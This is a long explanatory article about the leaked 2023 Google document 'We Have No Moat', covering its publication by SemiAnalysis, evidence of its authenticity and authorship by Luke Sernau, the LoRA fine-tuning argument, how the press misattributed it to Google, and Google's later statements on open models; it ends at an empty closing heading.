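# The Leaked Google Document "We Have No Moat": How It Got Out, Who Wrote It and Whether It Spoke for Google

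## What did SemiAnalysis publish in May 2023, and what did the document say?

On 4 May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published an internal Google document under the heading "We Have No Moat, And neither does OpenAI". In it, a Google employee writing for colleagues argued that AI models which anyone can download and adapt would outcompete those of Google and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Google had not released the text, and SemiAnalysis presented it as a leak.

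SemiAnalysis was then a small firm with a specialist readership. The Inside View's *Dylan Patel on the Deep Learning Supply Chain*, an interview with the firm's founder from around that time, describes it as a boutique semiconductor research and consulting firm with about 50,000 newsletter subscribers. It now claims more than 318,000. Patel began consulting alongside a job in 2017, went full time in 2020 and started the newsletter in 2021 out of boredom. Most of the posts listed in SemiAnalysis' *Sitemap* (2023) are about chips and data centres. The post before the Google document covered an Intel processor, and the one after it covered Meta's AI hardware. In a podcast later in 2023, Latent Space's *The State of Silicon and the GPU Poors*, Patel regretted that many people knew the firm only for its leaks, and described the Google one as "stuff that comes along" beside the real work on supply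 chains.

In business, a moat is an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy and that protects a company's profits. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) explains that a moat may be a size that lowers costs, a patent, a high cost of entry or a well-known brand. People associate the term with the investor Warren Buffett, who wrote in 1999 that investors should look at a company's competitive advantage "and, above all, the durability of that advantage". The Google author granted that Google's models were still slightly better than the free ones but denied that the lead would last.

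### The publisher's note

Above the document stands a short introduction in which Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, made these claims:

- An anonymous person shared the text on a public Discord server (a group chat that anyone with the link can join) and gave permission to republish it.
- The text came from a researcher within Google.
- SemiAnalysis had verified its authenticity.
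- SemiAnalysis had changed only the formatting and removed links to internal web pages.
- The text was the opinion of one Google employee and not of the entire firm.
- SemiAnalysis disagreed with it, as did other researchers whom the firm had asked, and would publish its own views separately for subscribers.

The permission came from the person who posted the text, not from Google. Patel and Ahmad did not explain how they had verified the document, so their claim about its source needs outside support. They also did not name the author. Daniel identified him the next day as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer.

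### Google's position in early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two months it had a remarkable number of users, even by the lower of two figures. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported an estimate by the bank UBS that 100 million people used it in January. The programmer Willison (2023), in *19th February 2023*, distrusted that estimate, which rested on data from a web-traffic firm. He preferred a press report of more than 30 million users, which cited two people with knowledge of the figures.

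Google's managers reacted by declaring a "code red", as Grant and Metz reported in the *New York Times*. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later said that the phrase was not his but did not deny that someone had used it (Fortune, 2023). On 6 February, in *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) announced a rival chatbot, Bard, at first for selected testers only. Bard made a factual error in its first advertisement. Two days after the announcement, *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had lost about $100 billion in market value. The leaked document opens by saying that Google had done "a lot of looking over our shoulders at OpenAI" and had missed a third competitor.

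The third competitor was the loose community of researchers and hobbyists who work on open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and run. The author wrote "open source", though many such models carry restrictive licences. The community's opportunity came from LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights (or "parameters"), which Meta launched on 24 February 2023. Meta published the code but not the weights, which leaked to the public on 3 March, according to the document's timeline. Daniel's article gives February, the month of the launch. Meta's licence still ruled out commercial use, but after the leak anyone could experiment with the models.

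### Changing a large model cheaply

People who download a model usually want to change it, for example to make it follow instructions or answer questions about law. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes expensive hardware. "We Have No Moat" bases its argument on a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which the trade publication The Next Platform credits to Microsoft.

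A language model consists largely of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Take one with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning may alter all of them. LoRA leaves the original matrix W untouched and learns a correction to add to it:

W′ = W + BA

Here B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same shape as W, so the two can be added, but B and A together hold only 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, one 256th as many as W. The number 8 is the rank of the update, and it limits how varied the correction can be. With rank 1, the reduction in this example rises to a factor of 2,048, and it is greater still for a larger matrix, which is how the author could write of a reduction "by a factor of up to several thousand". LoRA leaves all the original parameters unchanged, so The Next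 Platform was not quite right to tell its readers that it finds the parameters that need changing and retrains only those.

Because the update is small, people can also share it as a separate file, without the model it modifies. The author thought this made the updates independent of Meta's licence, but gave no support for that legal opinion.

The author also called such updates "stackable". One person trains a correction that makes the model follow instructions, another adds one for dialogue, a third one for the use of software tools, and each builds on what came before:

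W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃

Each correction has rank 8, but the sum of three can have rank 24, and the sum of 512 could in principle reach the full 4,096. Many corrections that each take little compute can therefore add up to a change of as high a rank as full fine-tuning allows. The result may still be poor, because corrections that different people train separately can interfere with one another, and the author reported no test of this.

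A company that trains a new model from scratch, however, loses the accumulated corrections, because they fit only the old weights. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, concluded on the day of publication that the ability to train large models on expensive hardware was a much smaller competitive advantage than people had thought.

### Six weeks of releases

As evidence that this was already happening, the author attached a timeline. In outline it runs as follows.

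| Date (2023) | Event, as the author recorded it |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Meta launches LLaMA without publishing the weights |
| 3 March | The weights leak |
| 12 March | A programmer runs LLaMA, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's miniature computer |
| 13 March | Stanford releases Alpaca, a LLaMA that follows instructions; another developer uses LoRA to do the same training in hours on one gaming graphics card |
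| 18 March | LLaMA runs at a practical speed on a MacBook, with each weight stored in only 4 bits |
| 19 March | A group from several universities releases Vicuna; training cost $300 |
| 25 March | The company Nomic releases GPT4All and gathers several models in one place; training cost $100 |
| 28 March | The chip company Cerebras releases models trained from scratch, independent of LLaMA; a separate project teaches LLaMA to handle images in one hour of training |
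| 3 April | Berkeley launches Koala; training cost $100 |
| 15 April | Open Assistant releases a chat model, and the human ratings of answers behind it |

Not all the dates in the document are reliable. The author dated Vicuna to 19 March but linked to an announcement whose URL is dated 30 March. A chart in the document puts Alpaca and Vicuna one week apart, but the later date would make the gap two and a half weeks, which is still fast. The author also relied on comparisons in which Vicuna, Koala and Open Assistant came close to Bard or ChatGPT, but conceded that the method behind the Vicuna result was "suspect".

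The costs in the table cover only fine-tuning, not the training of LLaMA, which Meta had already paid for. The same is true of the $100 in the document's most quotable comparison, that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

### From cheap fine-tuning to Google's business

The author also argued that if an update costs about $100 and takes less than a day, very many people can try out ideas, and the improvements that work will accumulate. In the author's view, these eventually outweigh the head start of a larger model, which its owner can revise only slowly and at great expense. Data had become cheaper too. Many of the projects trained on small, carefully chosen sets of examples, often the best answers of an existing chatbot. Vicuna's makers used some 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online,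 which got them around OpenAI's restrictions on access to its model.

The author supported the prediction with a precedent from image generation. Stable Diffusion, an open image model, had attracted add-ons, marketplaces and user interfaces that OpenAI's closed DALL-E had not. The author thought Stable Diffusion had soon overtaken DALL-E in cultural impact, but left open whether the same would happen with language models.

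SemiAnalysis disagreed with the document. No title in its list of 2023 posts names a reply, but two later articles show where the firm differed. Nine days after the document was published, Patel and Wisdom (2023) argued in *On Device AI* that large models on servers would beat small ones on phones and laptops. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), a processor has to fetch all of the model's weights from memory. A server can share each fetch among hundreds of users, while a phone has only one. They put the minimum speed for comfortable reading at about 8 tokens a second, whereas the Google author had cited 5 tokens a second on a Pixel phone as a sign of progress. This objection applies to running models on personal devices, though, and a business can run an open model on rented servers.

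In the second article, *Google Gemini Eats The World*, Patel and Nishball (2023) wrote in August that many open-source developers were wasting their time by fine-tuning small models for leaderboards that reward style over accuracy. If that is right, the many small improvements add up to little. They also called Google the most compute-rich firm in the world, which amounts to saying that it had a moat.

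The author concluded that customers would therefore not pay for a model with restrictions on its use if a free one without them was comparable in quality. Secrecy would not protect Google either, because its researchers regularly left for other companies and took what they knew with them. The author also called the idea of controlling misuse through restrictions "a fiction", since anyone with a forbidden purpose could pick one of the freely available models.

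The one clear winner was Meta. Outsiders were improving its architecture for nothing, and Meta could build their work into its own products. Google knew this position from Android, its phone operating system, and from the Chrome browser, both of which it had built on open-source code while keeping the platform, and much of the influence over where it went, in its own hands. The author wanted it to do the same with language models, and made several recommendations:

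- Google should learn from and collaborate with people outside the company, and give priority to integrations with other firms' products.
- It should take small models seriously, meaning those below 20 billion parameters, and stop treating them as an afterthought.
- Before training a new giant model it should ask whether the application needs one, and where it does, carry over as much as possible of what the old model could do.
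- It should take the lead in the open community, which "probably" meant publishing the weights of small versions of ULM, an internal Google model.

In that last proposal, the author named only small variants for release and described even that as an uncomfortable step that meant giving up some control. Some of the coverage made the proposal sound broader. Daniel, for example, summarised it as a call to open Google's AI platform to the public.

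On its face, the document argues against what Google was doing at the time. The author wrote as one employee to others, using "we", and said Google was drifting defensively towards releases that tightly controlled how people used its models. The author expected colleagues to object that it was unfair for Google to share its work while OpenAI kept its own closed, and answered that Google was already sharing everything with OpenAI, because OpenAI kept hiring away Google's senior researchers.

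## How did the document get out, and how do we know it is genuine?

The document is genuine. Within about a day of its publication, a Google spokesman confirmed that an employee had written it, and Bloomberg named the employee as Luke Sernau. It is much less clear how the document left the company.

Bloomberg's story is the main source for what happened inside Google. Its reporters, Love, Metz and Alba (2023), in *‘We have no secret sauce’*, wrote that Sernau published the document on an internal system in early April 2023 and that colleagues then shared it widely. With what SemiAnalysis added about Discord, the route looks like this:

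| Step | Date | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sernau posts the document on an internal Google system | Early April 2023 | Love and colleagues, who give no source for the date |
| Employees share it thousands of times | The following weeks | One unnamed person, speaking to Love and colleagues |
| Somebody takes a copy out of Google | Unknown | Nobody |
| An anonymous person posts it on a public Discord server | Unknown | Patel and Ahmad |
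| SemiAnalysis publishes it | 4 May 2023 | The post itself |

### The route out of Google

The person who told Bloomberg about the sharing asked for anonymity because they were not authorized to discuss internal company matters. Nobody else has confirmed the figure. If it is even roughly right, a great many employees could have copied the document. Bloomberg did not suggest that Sernau had leaked it himself.

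SemiAnalysis is the only source for the claim that the document was posted on Discord. Patel and Ahmad did not name the server, date the message or reproduce it. Later accounts repeat the claim without adding to it. The Next Platform, for instance, wrote that "for all we know" the text was still on Discord, so its writer had evidently not seen it there. The server's name, the original message and the poster's identity do not appear to have become public since.

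The person who posted the document may not have been the one who leaked it. A Google employee may have put it on the server directly or sent it to a friend who did, and it may have passed through several private chats first. SemiAnalysis did not say whether the poster worked at Google.

The poster's permission to republish has little legal meaning. Under American law, employers normally own the copyright in what employees write as part of their job, so even Sernau probably could not have given that permission, let alone a stranger on Discord. The permission does suggest that SemiAnalysis had some contact with the poster, unless it was part of the original message. The Next Platform advised its readers to read the text before it disappeared, and guessed that Google's public relations staff had already had it removed from Discord. The copy on SemiAnalysis' site is still there.

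### A problem with the dates

Bloomberg's date of early April does not fit the text that SemiAnalysis published. The last entry in the timeline is for 15 April, when Open Assistant released its chat model. The entry includes a comparison in which people preferred the new model's answers 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.7%. Sernau could hardly have written that in the first days of the month.

Another passage points to early April. Sernau wrote that outsiders got hold of LLaMA at the beginning of March and that "barely a month later" they had produced many improved variants. A month after the 3 March leak is 3 April, while 15 April is more than six weeks after it. Yet the same sentence lists RLHF among the improvements. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and the timeline uses the term only for Open Assistant's release.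 Either "barely a month" was loose wording, or Sernau changed the sentence later.

There are at least two ordinary explanations:

- Sernau posted the document in early April and went on updating it. A dated list at the end is the easiest part of a text to extend, and anyone who copied the document later in the month would have copied the newer entries too.
- Bloomberg's date is loose. A person asked in May about something from the middle of April might well call it early April. Latent Space's *No Moat*, a podcast episode of 5 May, also dates the document to early April, and Baker City Herald's *Google Employee Makes Scathing Criticism* (2023) has it circulating inside Google since April. Neither gives a source of its own, so both may simply be following Bloomberg.

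It is also possible that somebody added the last entry after the text left Google. Patel and Ahmad said that the only changes were to formatting and internal links, but they could vouch only for their own handling of the text, not the poster's. There is no sign of tampering, and the entry reads like the rest of the timeline.

The evidence does not show which of these explanations is right, but none of them casts doubt on the document's origin. If Sernau wrote the last entry, the copy that reached SemiAnalysis left Google between 15 April and 4 May, which fits SemiAnalysis' description of the leak as very recent.

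### Google's confirmation in May

The best evidence that the document is authentic is a Google spokesman's reported confirmation that an employee wrote it. The spokesman added that it was not an official strategy document. TechCentral, a South African news site, carried the statement in what appears to be an earlier version of Bloomberg's story, by the same three reporters, which does not name the document's author. The version on Fortune's site omits the statement.

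The confirmation is strong evidence because it came from Google's spokesman and the document was embarrassing. Google could have refused to comment, and it had no obvious reason to accept a forgery as the work of its own staff. In Bloomberg's account, however, the spokesman did not name the employee or say whether the published wording matched the original.

The reporters also had their own evidence, "documentation" that they did not describe but said showed the author to be a senior software engineer at Google. They had asked the engineer for comment before they printed a name, so they must already have known, or believed they knew, who it was.

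The version that Fortune carried on the morning of 5 May adds Sernau's name and the account of the internal sharing, but drops the remark about documentation and the spokesman's confirmation, which was the most direct proof that the document was genuine. Google does not seem to have withdrawn anything. The text still says that "the spokesperson for Google" gave no comment on the content, although it no longer introduces that person. Most likely, an editor thought the confirmation unnecessary once the story named Sernau, and overlooked the remaining reference to the spokesperson.

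### What Demis Hassabis said in July

The question came up again two months later. On 10 July 2023, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, was the guest on Decoder, a podcast from the technology site The Verge. In the episode, published as *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle* (2023), the host, Nilay Patel, described the document and asked whether it was real.

"I think that memo was real," Hassabis replied. He said that Google engineers often wrote such documents and that some leaked and went viral. He said he would not take the memo too seriously, since "these are just opinions". He had not read it in detail but disagreed with its conclusions.

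Roth reported the exchange for The Verge in *That Google memo about having ‘no moat’ in AI was real* and wrote that "we seemingly have confirmation". The caution was reasonable, but Google's spokesman had already given Bloomberg firmer confirmation in May.

Hassabis was far more senior than a spokesman, but his answer is weaker evidence. He said "I think", which people don't usually say about something they have checked, and he had not studied the text. He was also not in charge of Google's main AI research group when Sernau is supposed to have posted the document. DeepMind was then a separate company under Alphabet, and Google did not announce DeepMind's merger with Google Brain, which had done much of the work on language models, until 20 April. His answer does show that the head of the merged division accepted the document as real and saw no point in disowning it.

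Hassabis also gave reasons for disagreeing. He said Google and DeepMind had a long record of openness, citing the transformer (the design behind most large language models), the programming library TensorFlow, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But he said a company also had to consider its commercial interests and safety. People with bad intentions who could not build a powerful system themselves might still be able to adapt one that someone else had released. He conceded that this risk had been "quite theoretical" until then, but expected it to matter more as systems became more capable.

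This answers only part of Sernau's argument. Sernau dismissed restrictions on the models of spring 2023, while Hassabis was mostly concerned with later, stronger ones, so both could be right. On competition, Hassabis said he would bet on Google because of its record of breakthroughs. Sernau had not denied that record, and Hassabis did not address his point about departing researchers.

### SemiAnalysis' own check

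SemiAnalysis was the first to say that the document was authentic, but its readers had no way to judge the claim. Wallstreetcn's *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026), a Chinese financial news site's portrait of Dylan Patel, later gave a second-hand account, saying that he verified the document "through insiders". The article draws in part on a profile of Patel in The Information, an American technology publication, and credits it for an anecdote about a visit to his office, but gives no source for theّ statement about insiders.

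The account is plausible. Patel's business depends on people telling him things that companies have not announced, and The Information describes how he scoops details of the inner workings of the chip company Nvidia. So many Google employees had apparently seen the document that someone with a contact there could have checked it in minutes. But "insiders" could mean one person or several, and they could have confirmed that the document existed without comparing the published text with the original line by line. Google later confirmed that the document was genuine, which is stronger evidence than anything SemiAnalysis published.

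### Willison's judgement on the day

Simon Willison reached the same conclusion on 4 May with much less evidence. He called the document's source "vague" but wrote that "it looks real to me", and added that the analysis would stand on its own even if the document were fake. He was pleased that it linked to one of his blog posts.

The text contains references one would expect from a Google employee writing for colleagues. Its author distinguishes the company Cerebras from "our own Cerebra", proposes releasing versions of ULM and mentions "Data Doesn't Do What You Think" without explaining what it is. These references are weak proof, because most outsiders could not check them and a forger could have made them up.

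Later on 4 May, Willison joined a live audio discussion on Twitter. About 2,700 people listened, and Latent Space released the recording as a podcast episode. At the start, he said there were good reasons to believe the document came from Google. Half an hour in, he said someone with contacts at Google had told him that people there were confirming the leak. He named neither his source nor the employees, so listeners got this confirmation third-hand.

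The published transcript, which is full of errors, quotes Willison as saying that the document "wasn't even legit". He cannot have meant that, because he raised his confidence to ten out of ten at the same time. Latent Space headed the passage "Google Origin Confirmed". His claim was only a rumour, though a correct one, and Bloomberg's reporting soon made it unnecessary as evidence.

### Luke Sernau, engineer or researcher

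The evidence that Sernau wrote the document is good, but it is narrower than the evidence that the document is genuine because it rests on Bloomberg's reporting alone. Other outlets named him on 5 and 6 May without giving evidence of their own. Sernau did not respond to Bloomberg, and neither he nor Alphabet responded to Fortune (2023). He does not appear to have commented publicly on the document since then. Bloomberg's reporters had documents and at least one source inside the company, and there is no sign that Google disputed the name, so there is little reason to doubt them.

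SemiAnalysis had described the author as a researcher. According to the Baker City Herald, Sernau's LinkedIn page listed him as a senior software engineer at Google since March 2019 and as founder and chief executive of BetterEngineering.org. He was based in Seattle. Both descriptions could be accurate, because some software engineers at Google work on research projects. But an unnamed chief executive told the host of Latent Space that Sernau did not seem to work in the parts of Google that dealt with AI. The remark came second-hand, from someone who was criticising the document, and nobody seems to have established which team Sernau was on.

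His position at Google matters for only some of what he wrote. Anyone could have compiled the timeline from public releases, and the argument about cheap fine-tuning does not depend on inside knowledge. A few claims do depend on it, including that Google was making too little use of LoRA and that its teams seldom built training data by selecting an existing model's best answers. A member of those teams would have known this directly, while an engineer elsewhere in the company might have been repeating what colleagues said.

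### Why some readers credit Dylan Patel

Bloomberg had named Sernau as the author by 5 May, but some later accounts leave him out or credit someone else. The wrong credits come from the layout of the original post. SemiAnalysis put its own introduction and the whole Google document on one page, under the byline of Dylan Patel and Afzal Ahmad. The page ends with a copyright notice in Patel's name and does not include Sernau's name anywhere. Anyone who copies the author from the top of the page, or uses software that does so, will credit the publishers with the text.

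One reader published notes online about Patel and Ahmad's post that list Dylan Patel as the author, omit Ahmad, and begin the extracts with the document's opening lines. The notes therefore credit Patel with an argument he had said he disagreed with.

Others treat the author as unknown. *We Have No Moat*, a Linux Foundation blog post looking back on the leak, attributes the document to an "unnamed Google AI engineer". An accurate citation would name Sernau as the author, based on Bloomberg's reporting, and credit Patel and Ahmad with publishing the text and writing the introduction.

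## How did one engineer's document come to be read as Google's view?

SemiAnalysis published the document as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Sernau's own heading does not include the word "Google". Patel and Ahmad put the company's name in front of a first-person quotation, which made Google look like the speaker. They were more careful in the subtitle, which says that a leaked document "claims" the prediction is true, and in the note beneath, which attributes the text to one employee. But titles are repeated more widely than notes, and some writers were soon describing the document as an admission by Google.

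### One news story under four headlines

Several outlets ran Bloomberg's story with almost the same text but wrote their own headlines. Bloomberg Law's original, *Google Falling Behind in AI Arms Race, Senior Engineer Warns* (2023), makes clear that the warning came from one person. The Indian newspaper Business Standard ran the story as Love, Metz and Alba's *Google behind in AI race, open-source communities a threat* (2023) and also credited a "senior engineer". TechCentral left the engineer out of its headline, "Google is 'falling behind' in the AI arms race", and mentioned him only in the line below.

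Fortune ran a story by Love and colleagues under the headline "Top Google engineer admits tech giant is falling behind". The story itself called Sernau a senior software engineer, which is a job title rather than a leadership position, and said he had written "a critique". The words "top" and "admits" appear only in the headline. "Admits" implies that the claim is true and that Sernau was reluctant to make it, whereas "warns" would have left open the possibility that he was wrong. Fortune also ran its own article that day, which credited Sernau by name throughout.

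Other outlets made clear that the document came from one person. Business Insider's *Google and OpenAI will lose the AI arms race to open-source engineers* (2023) ended its headline with "a Googler said in a leaked document". The Decoder's *Someone at Google thinks open-source AI is winning the race* cautioned near the top that the document was probably a single opinion and that nothing indicated it would influence Google's strategy. The Decoder also suggested that the author might have been responding to Jeff Dean, Google's AI chief, who had reportedly told staff in February to share less of their research. If so, the document was evidence of disagreement inside Google.

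Gizmodo's headline, *Senior Google Engineer Claims Company’s AI Lacks ‘Secret Sauce’*, is accurate, but the article opens by saying that Google's AI releases lack a spark and that "even the engineers inside the company know it". This attributes one engineer's claim to Google's engineers in general and presents it as fact.

### From "the author" to "Google admitted"

Search Engine Journal's *Leaked Google Memo Admits Defeat By Open Source AI* shows most clearly how one engineer's view came to be presented as Google's. Its writer, Roger Montti, referred to "the author" in some sentences and "they" in others ("they admit"). Later he explained what "scares Google" and what was giving the company nightmares. He linked to SemiAnalysis but left out its note that the document was one employee's opinion. He also made the document sound gloomier than it was. He wrote that "they" acknowledged having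 already lost the struggle for AI dominance, but Sernau had written that Google was not positioned to win and that its models were still slightly better.

Sernau's advice changed in a similar way as others repeated it. He had proposed that Google publish the weights of some small models. Montti's "big takeaway" was that Google might soon start releasing its projects "on an open source basis". Thrive Agency, a marketing firm, then wrote that Google "is now considering releasing its projects on an open source basis". The wording is so close that the firm probably took it from Montti, directly or through another site, and presented his guess about Google's plans as fact.

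Thrive Agency also described the document as a memo "between executives" in which "Google admitted" that open source had surpassed it. JDM Web Technologies' *Google Admits Weakness in Being Defeated By Open-Source AI* went further and said the company had "openly acknowledged being defeated". The same sentence called the memo leaked and internal, which contradicts the claim that Google had acknowledged anything openly. Both posts are undated marketing material and worthless as evidence about Google, but they show that the document's claims could end up attributed to the company itself.

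SemiAnalysis' title seems to have led at least one reader to take the document as Google's view. In a post on Product Hunt, a site where people present and discuss new software, Yash repeated the title with a colon after "Google", which made the company the speaker. The post's heading, *Google says they have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*, attributed the words to Google explicitly. Yash wrote that they came from a leaked internal document but did not mention that it was one employee's opinion.

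### The "we" and the word "memo"

Sernau wrote "we" because he was addressing colleagues, but to readers outside the company, a sentence such as "We have no secret sauce" sounds like a corporate statement. Elsewhere he was plainly trying to persuade the company rather than speak for it, as when he wrote that Google "should establish itself a leader in the open source community". Bloomberg, Business Insider and The Decoder all quoted sentences containing "we" or "our" and still made clear that one employee had written them. The pronoun misleads readers mainly when the person quoting it doesn't say who wrote it.

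The press called the document a "memo", which may have added to the confusion, since a memo can be an instruction from management. The Economist's *A stochastic parrot in every pot* (2023), published online on 11 May, asked in its subtitle what "a leaked Google memo" revealed about the future of AI. According to the South African news site Daily Maverick (2023), The Economist compared the document in importance to Bill Gates's "Internet Tidal Wave" memo of 1995, which turned Microsoft towards the internet. Unlike Gates, who ran Microsoft and could order the change he wanted, Sernau could only recommend one.

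Latent Space made a better comparison, to the 2011 "Platforms Rant", in which the Google engineer Steve Yegge criticised his own employer. Still, not everyone who called the document a memo took it for Google's view. The Next Platform called it "the No Moat memo", but its article began by pointing out that Google's thousands of researchers and tens of thousands of software engineers all had their own opinions. Hassabis also called it a memo but dismissed its contents as opinion.

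### The missing name and the lost caveats

The author was publicly unknown for less than a day. The Business Standard's copy of Bloomberg's first version, last updated at 1:28 a.m. UTC on 5 May, does not name him. The version on Bloomberg Law names him and is marked 1:48 a.m., still the evening of 4 May in the United States.

Other writers took much longer to pick up the author's name. Sixteen hours later, *Google and Commoditization* (Battelle, 2023) credited "a senior researcher at Google", although SemiAnalysis had written only "a researcher". The Economist reportedly still called the author unknown a week after Bloomberg had named him, and on 21 May Daily Maverick wrote of "an anonymous Google insider".

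Because the author's name and job title were missing, it was easy to give him a higher rank. Harrison Dupré's Futurism article, *Leaked Google Memo Shows Fear of Losing the AI Race*, called him "a Google exec". It also reported that a Google spokesperson had confirmed to NBC that the memo was authentic but cautioned that it contained only one person's thoughts. Google had therefore made that point to at least two news organisations.

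Bloomberg's updated story, as it appeared on Fortune's site, included no caveat from Google. Business Insider wrote that Google had declined to comment on the record. Willison was discussing where the text came from, so he quoted only the first two sentences of SemiAnalysis' note and left out the one saying the document was a single employee's opinion. At least one repost, by Rose Law Group, did include the full note.

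If the missing name or the missing caveat were the whole explanation, the texts that supplied them should have described the author accurately. Some did and some did not:

| Source | Names Sernau? | Says it is one person's view? | How it describes the speaker or the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | No | Yes | "Someone at Google" |
| Business Insider | Yes | Not explicitly | "a Googler" |
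| Harrison Dupré | No | Yes | "a Google exec" |
| Latent Space | Yes | Not explicitly | "Google's internal panic" |
| Search Engine Journal | No | No | "they admit" |

### A story people already believed

The table's entry for Latent Space suggests another cause. Its written introduction starts with six months of bad news for Google: the code red, the loss of leading researchers, the hurried launch of Bard and the merger of its two AI laboratories. It then mentions the document, naming Sernau in the same sentence, as a sign that the company's panic was now "in full display". The hosts knew that one software engineer had written the text but still treated it as evidence of the mood of the whole company.

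The week before, Montti had asked on Twitter whether open source was taking the lead from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI while they fought each other. He now wrote that the leak "confirms that observation". An admission by Google would have supported his view much more strongly than one engineer's agreement.

Of all these causes, SemiAnalysis' title and the existing story of a company in trouble probably contributed most. The title put the words "Google" and "we" together, and the story made it believable that Google would say such a thing. This judgement is based on about a dozen texts, several of them obscure, which can't show how most readers understood the document.

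### Objections from the first days

Some people noticed the problem immediately. On an online forum about AI risk, someone had started a thread about the document under SemiAnalysis' title. One commenter called the title slightly misleading, because Google had issued no official statement, and proposed one that began "Unknown Google researcher says". The commenter thought people were taking the text more seriously because they did not know its author, and were treating it as a consensus within Google.

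The member who had started the thread agreed and explained that the title was copied from the original post. The opening message had already included the caveat that this was only one researcher's opinion, but the title did not.

Another commenter agreed that nobody should take the document as the view of Google, DeepMind or any department, but added that readers could not assume the author was a "random" employee either. The same commenter noticed that SemiAnalysis had said only that the text "originates from" a researcher, not that a researcher wrote it. Bloomberg's reporters found that the author was a software engineer.

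The first commenter's theory about anonymity was reasonable at the time, and it explains how people could mistake an engineer for an executive. But Latent Space knew the engineer's name and still described the entire company as panicking, which the theory does not explain.

The unnamed chief executive who told the host of Latent Space that Sernau did not seem to work on AI added that "software engineers don't understand moats". This objection to Sernau's expertise is a reason to be cautious about his claims on Google's business, but it does not affect whether someone can fine-tune a model for $100. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had an objection that applies whoever wrote the document. Although he championed open models, he had said repeatedly that closed models would always outperform them, because a company with a closed model can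 also use whatever the open community produces.

Willison thought the analysis stood on its own, whoever wrote it. That is fair for most of the argument, which rests on public releases that anyone can look up. But Google's name clearly affected how people received it. In the discussion that Willison joined on 4 May, one host called the document "the first highly credible statement" that open source was moving faster than closed source, and added that "they are scared". An outsider could have made the same argument about open models, but nobody would have taken it as a sign of fear at Google.

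The thousands of internal shares that Bloomberg's source described show that the document interested people at Google, but not how many agreed with it. Employees also share texts they want to argue with, and one person can share the same text many times. Even if several thousand different people had shared it, they would have been a small part of the workforce that The Next Platform described. Love and colleagues mentioned "spirited discussions" of AI among employees of Google and other technology companies, which does not suggest that everyone agreed. No count of Sernau's supporters and critics inside Google seems to be public.

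### Later citations

Later writers who cite the document do not agree on who wrote it, and academic work sometimes credits its publishers. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (Vake, Šinik and colleagues, 2025) studied models on a public leaderboard to find out what the open community contributes. Its literature review cites "the article by Patel et al." for the importance of that community and for its growth in the wake of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper names neither Sernau nor Google as the source of the argument.

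They also cite the article for the claim that people can now run a small enough model on a home graphics card, which is close to what Sernau wrote. They cite it again for the claim that building such models has a "high barrier to entry" because it takes so much time and money. Sernau is better known for writing that the barrier had fallen to one person with a laptop and a free evening. The two statements are compatible, since he meant experimenting on an existing model and Vake and colleagues meant developing new ones, but a reader who saw only the citation could easily mistake his main point.

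The attribution to Patel is wrong, but it at least avoids presenting the argument as Google's position.

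## What did Google itself say and do about open models, and was the document right?

Sundar Pichai, the person best placed to speak for Google, does not appear ever to have answered the document directly. On 25 April, nine days before SemiAnalysis published it, he said in Alphabet's *2023 Q1 Earnings Call* (2023) that past investment in AI had "positioned us well". Readers could easily take this for a rebuttal, because Sernau had written that Google was not "positioned to win", and Love and colleagues quoted Pichai's remark, as one from a recent earnings call, right after reporting that Google's spokesperson had no comment on the document's content. Pichai may have seen the document inside Google before the call, but his prepared remarks were a routine update for investors and did not mention competition from open models.

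His plans on that call went against Sernau's advice. He was merging Google's two AI laboratories and pooling their computing power to develop "the most capable AI systems". He praised Google's "open approach to AI development", but he meant the choice of chips that Google's cloud business offers to other AI companies.

A week after the leak, Nilay Patel interviewed Pichai for Decoder, and neither mentioned the document. In the transcript, *Google’s Sundar Pichai talks Search, AI, and dancing with Microsoft* (2023), Patel asked whether AI might do to Google Search what the personal computer did to the mainframe, by being worse in some ways but cheaper and easier to get. Sernau's worry was similar, although Patel had ChatGPT in mind. Pichai rejected the comparison and said Search was changing too. He also said a shortage of computing power had been holding back Google's work on more capable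 models, whereas Sernau thought giant models were themselves the problem.

Pichai came closest to an answer in July. On Alphabet's *2023 Q2 Earnings Call* (2023), a Goldman Sachs analyst asked him about open versus closed source and what would set Google apart. Pichai said that open source had "a critical role to play" and that Google would offer customers other companies' models, including open ones, alongside its own. He called Google one of the largest contributors to Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and pointed to Android and to Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome. Sernau had used nearly the same examples to argue that Google should publish weights of its own, which Pichai did not promise to do. Pichai saw Google's advantage partly in the infrastructure it designs for itself, including its AI chips. Sernau had said little about infrastructure, which open models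 also need.

Hassabis had rejected the document's conclusions two weeks earlier. Judging by what he and Pichai said, Google's official view was that open models mattered but Google would keep an advantage anyway. Google Cloud kept Pichai's promise. In Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with Google Cloud Platform CEO Thomas Kurian*, Kurian listed Meta's Llama 4 among the models customers could use there, alongside Google's own.

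### Gemini stayed closed and Gemma was open

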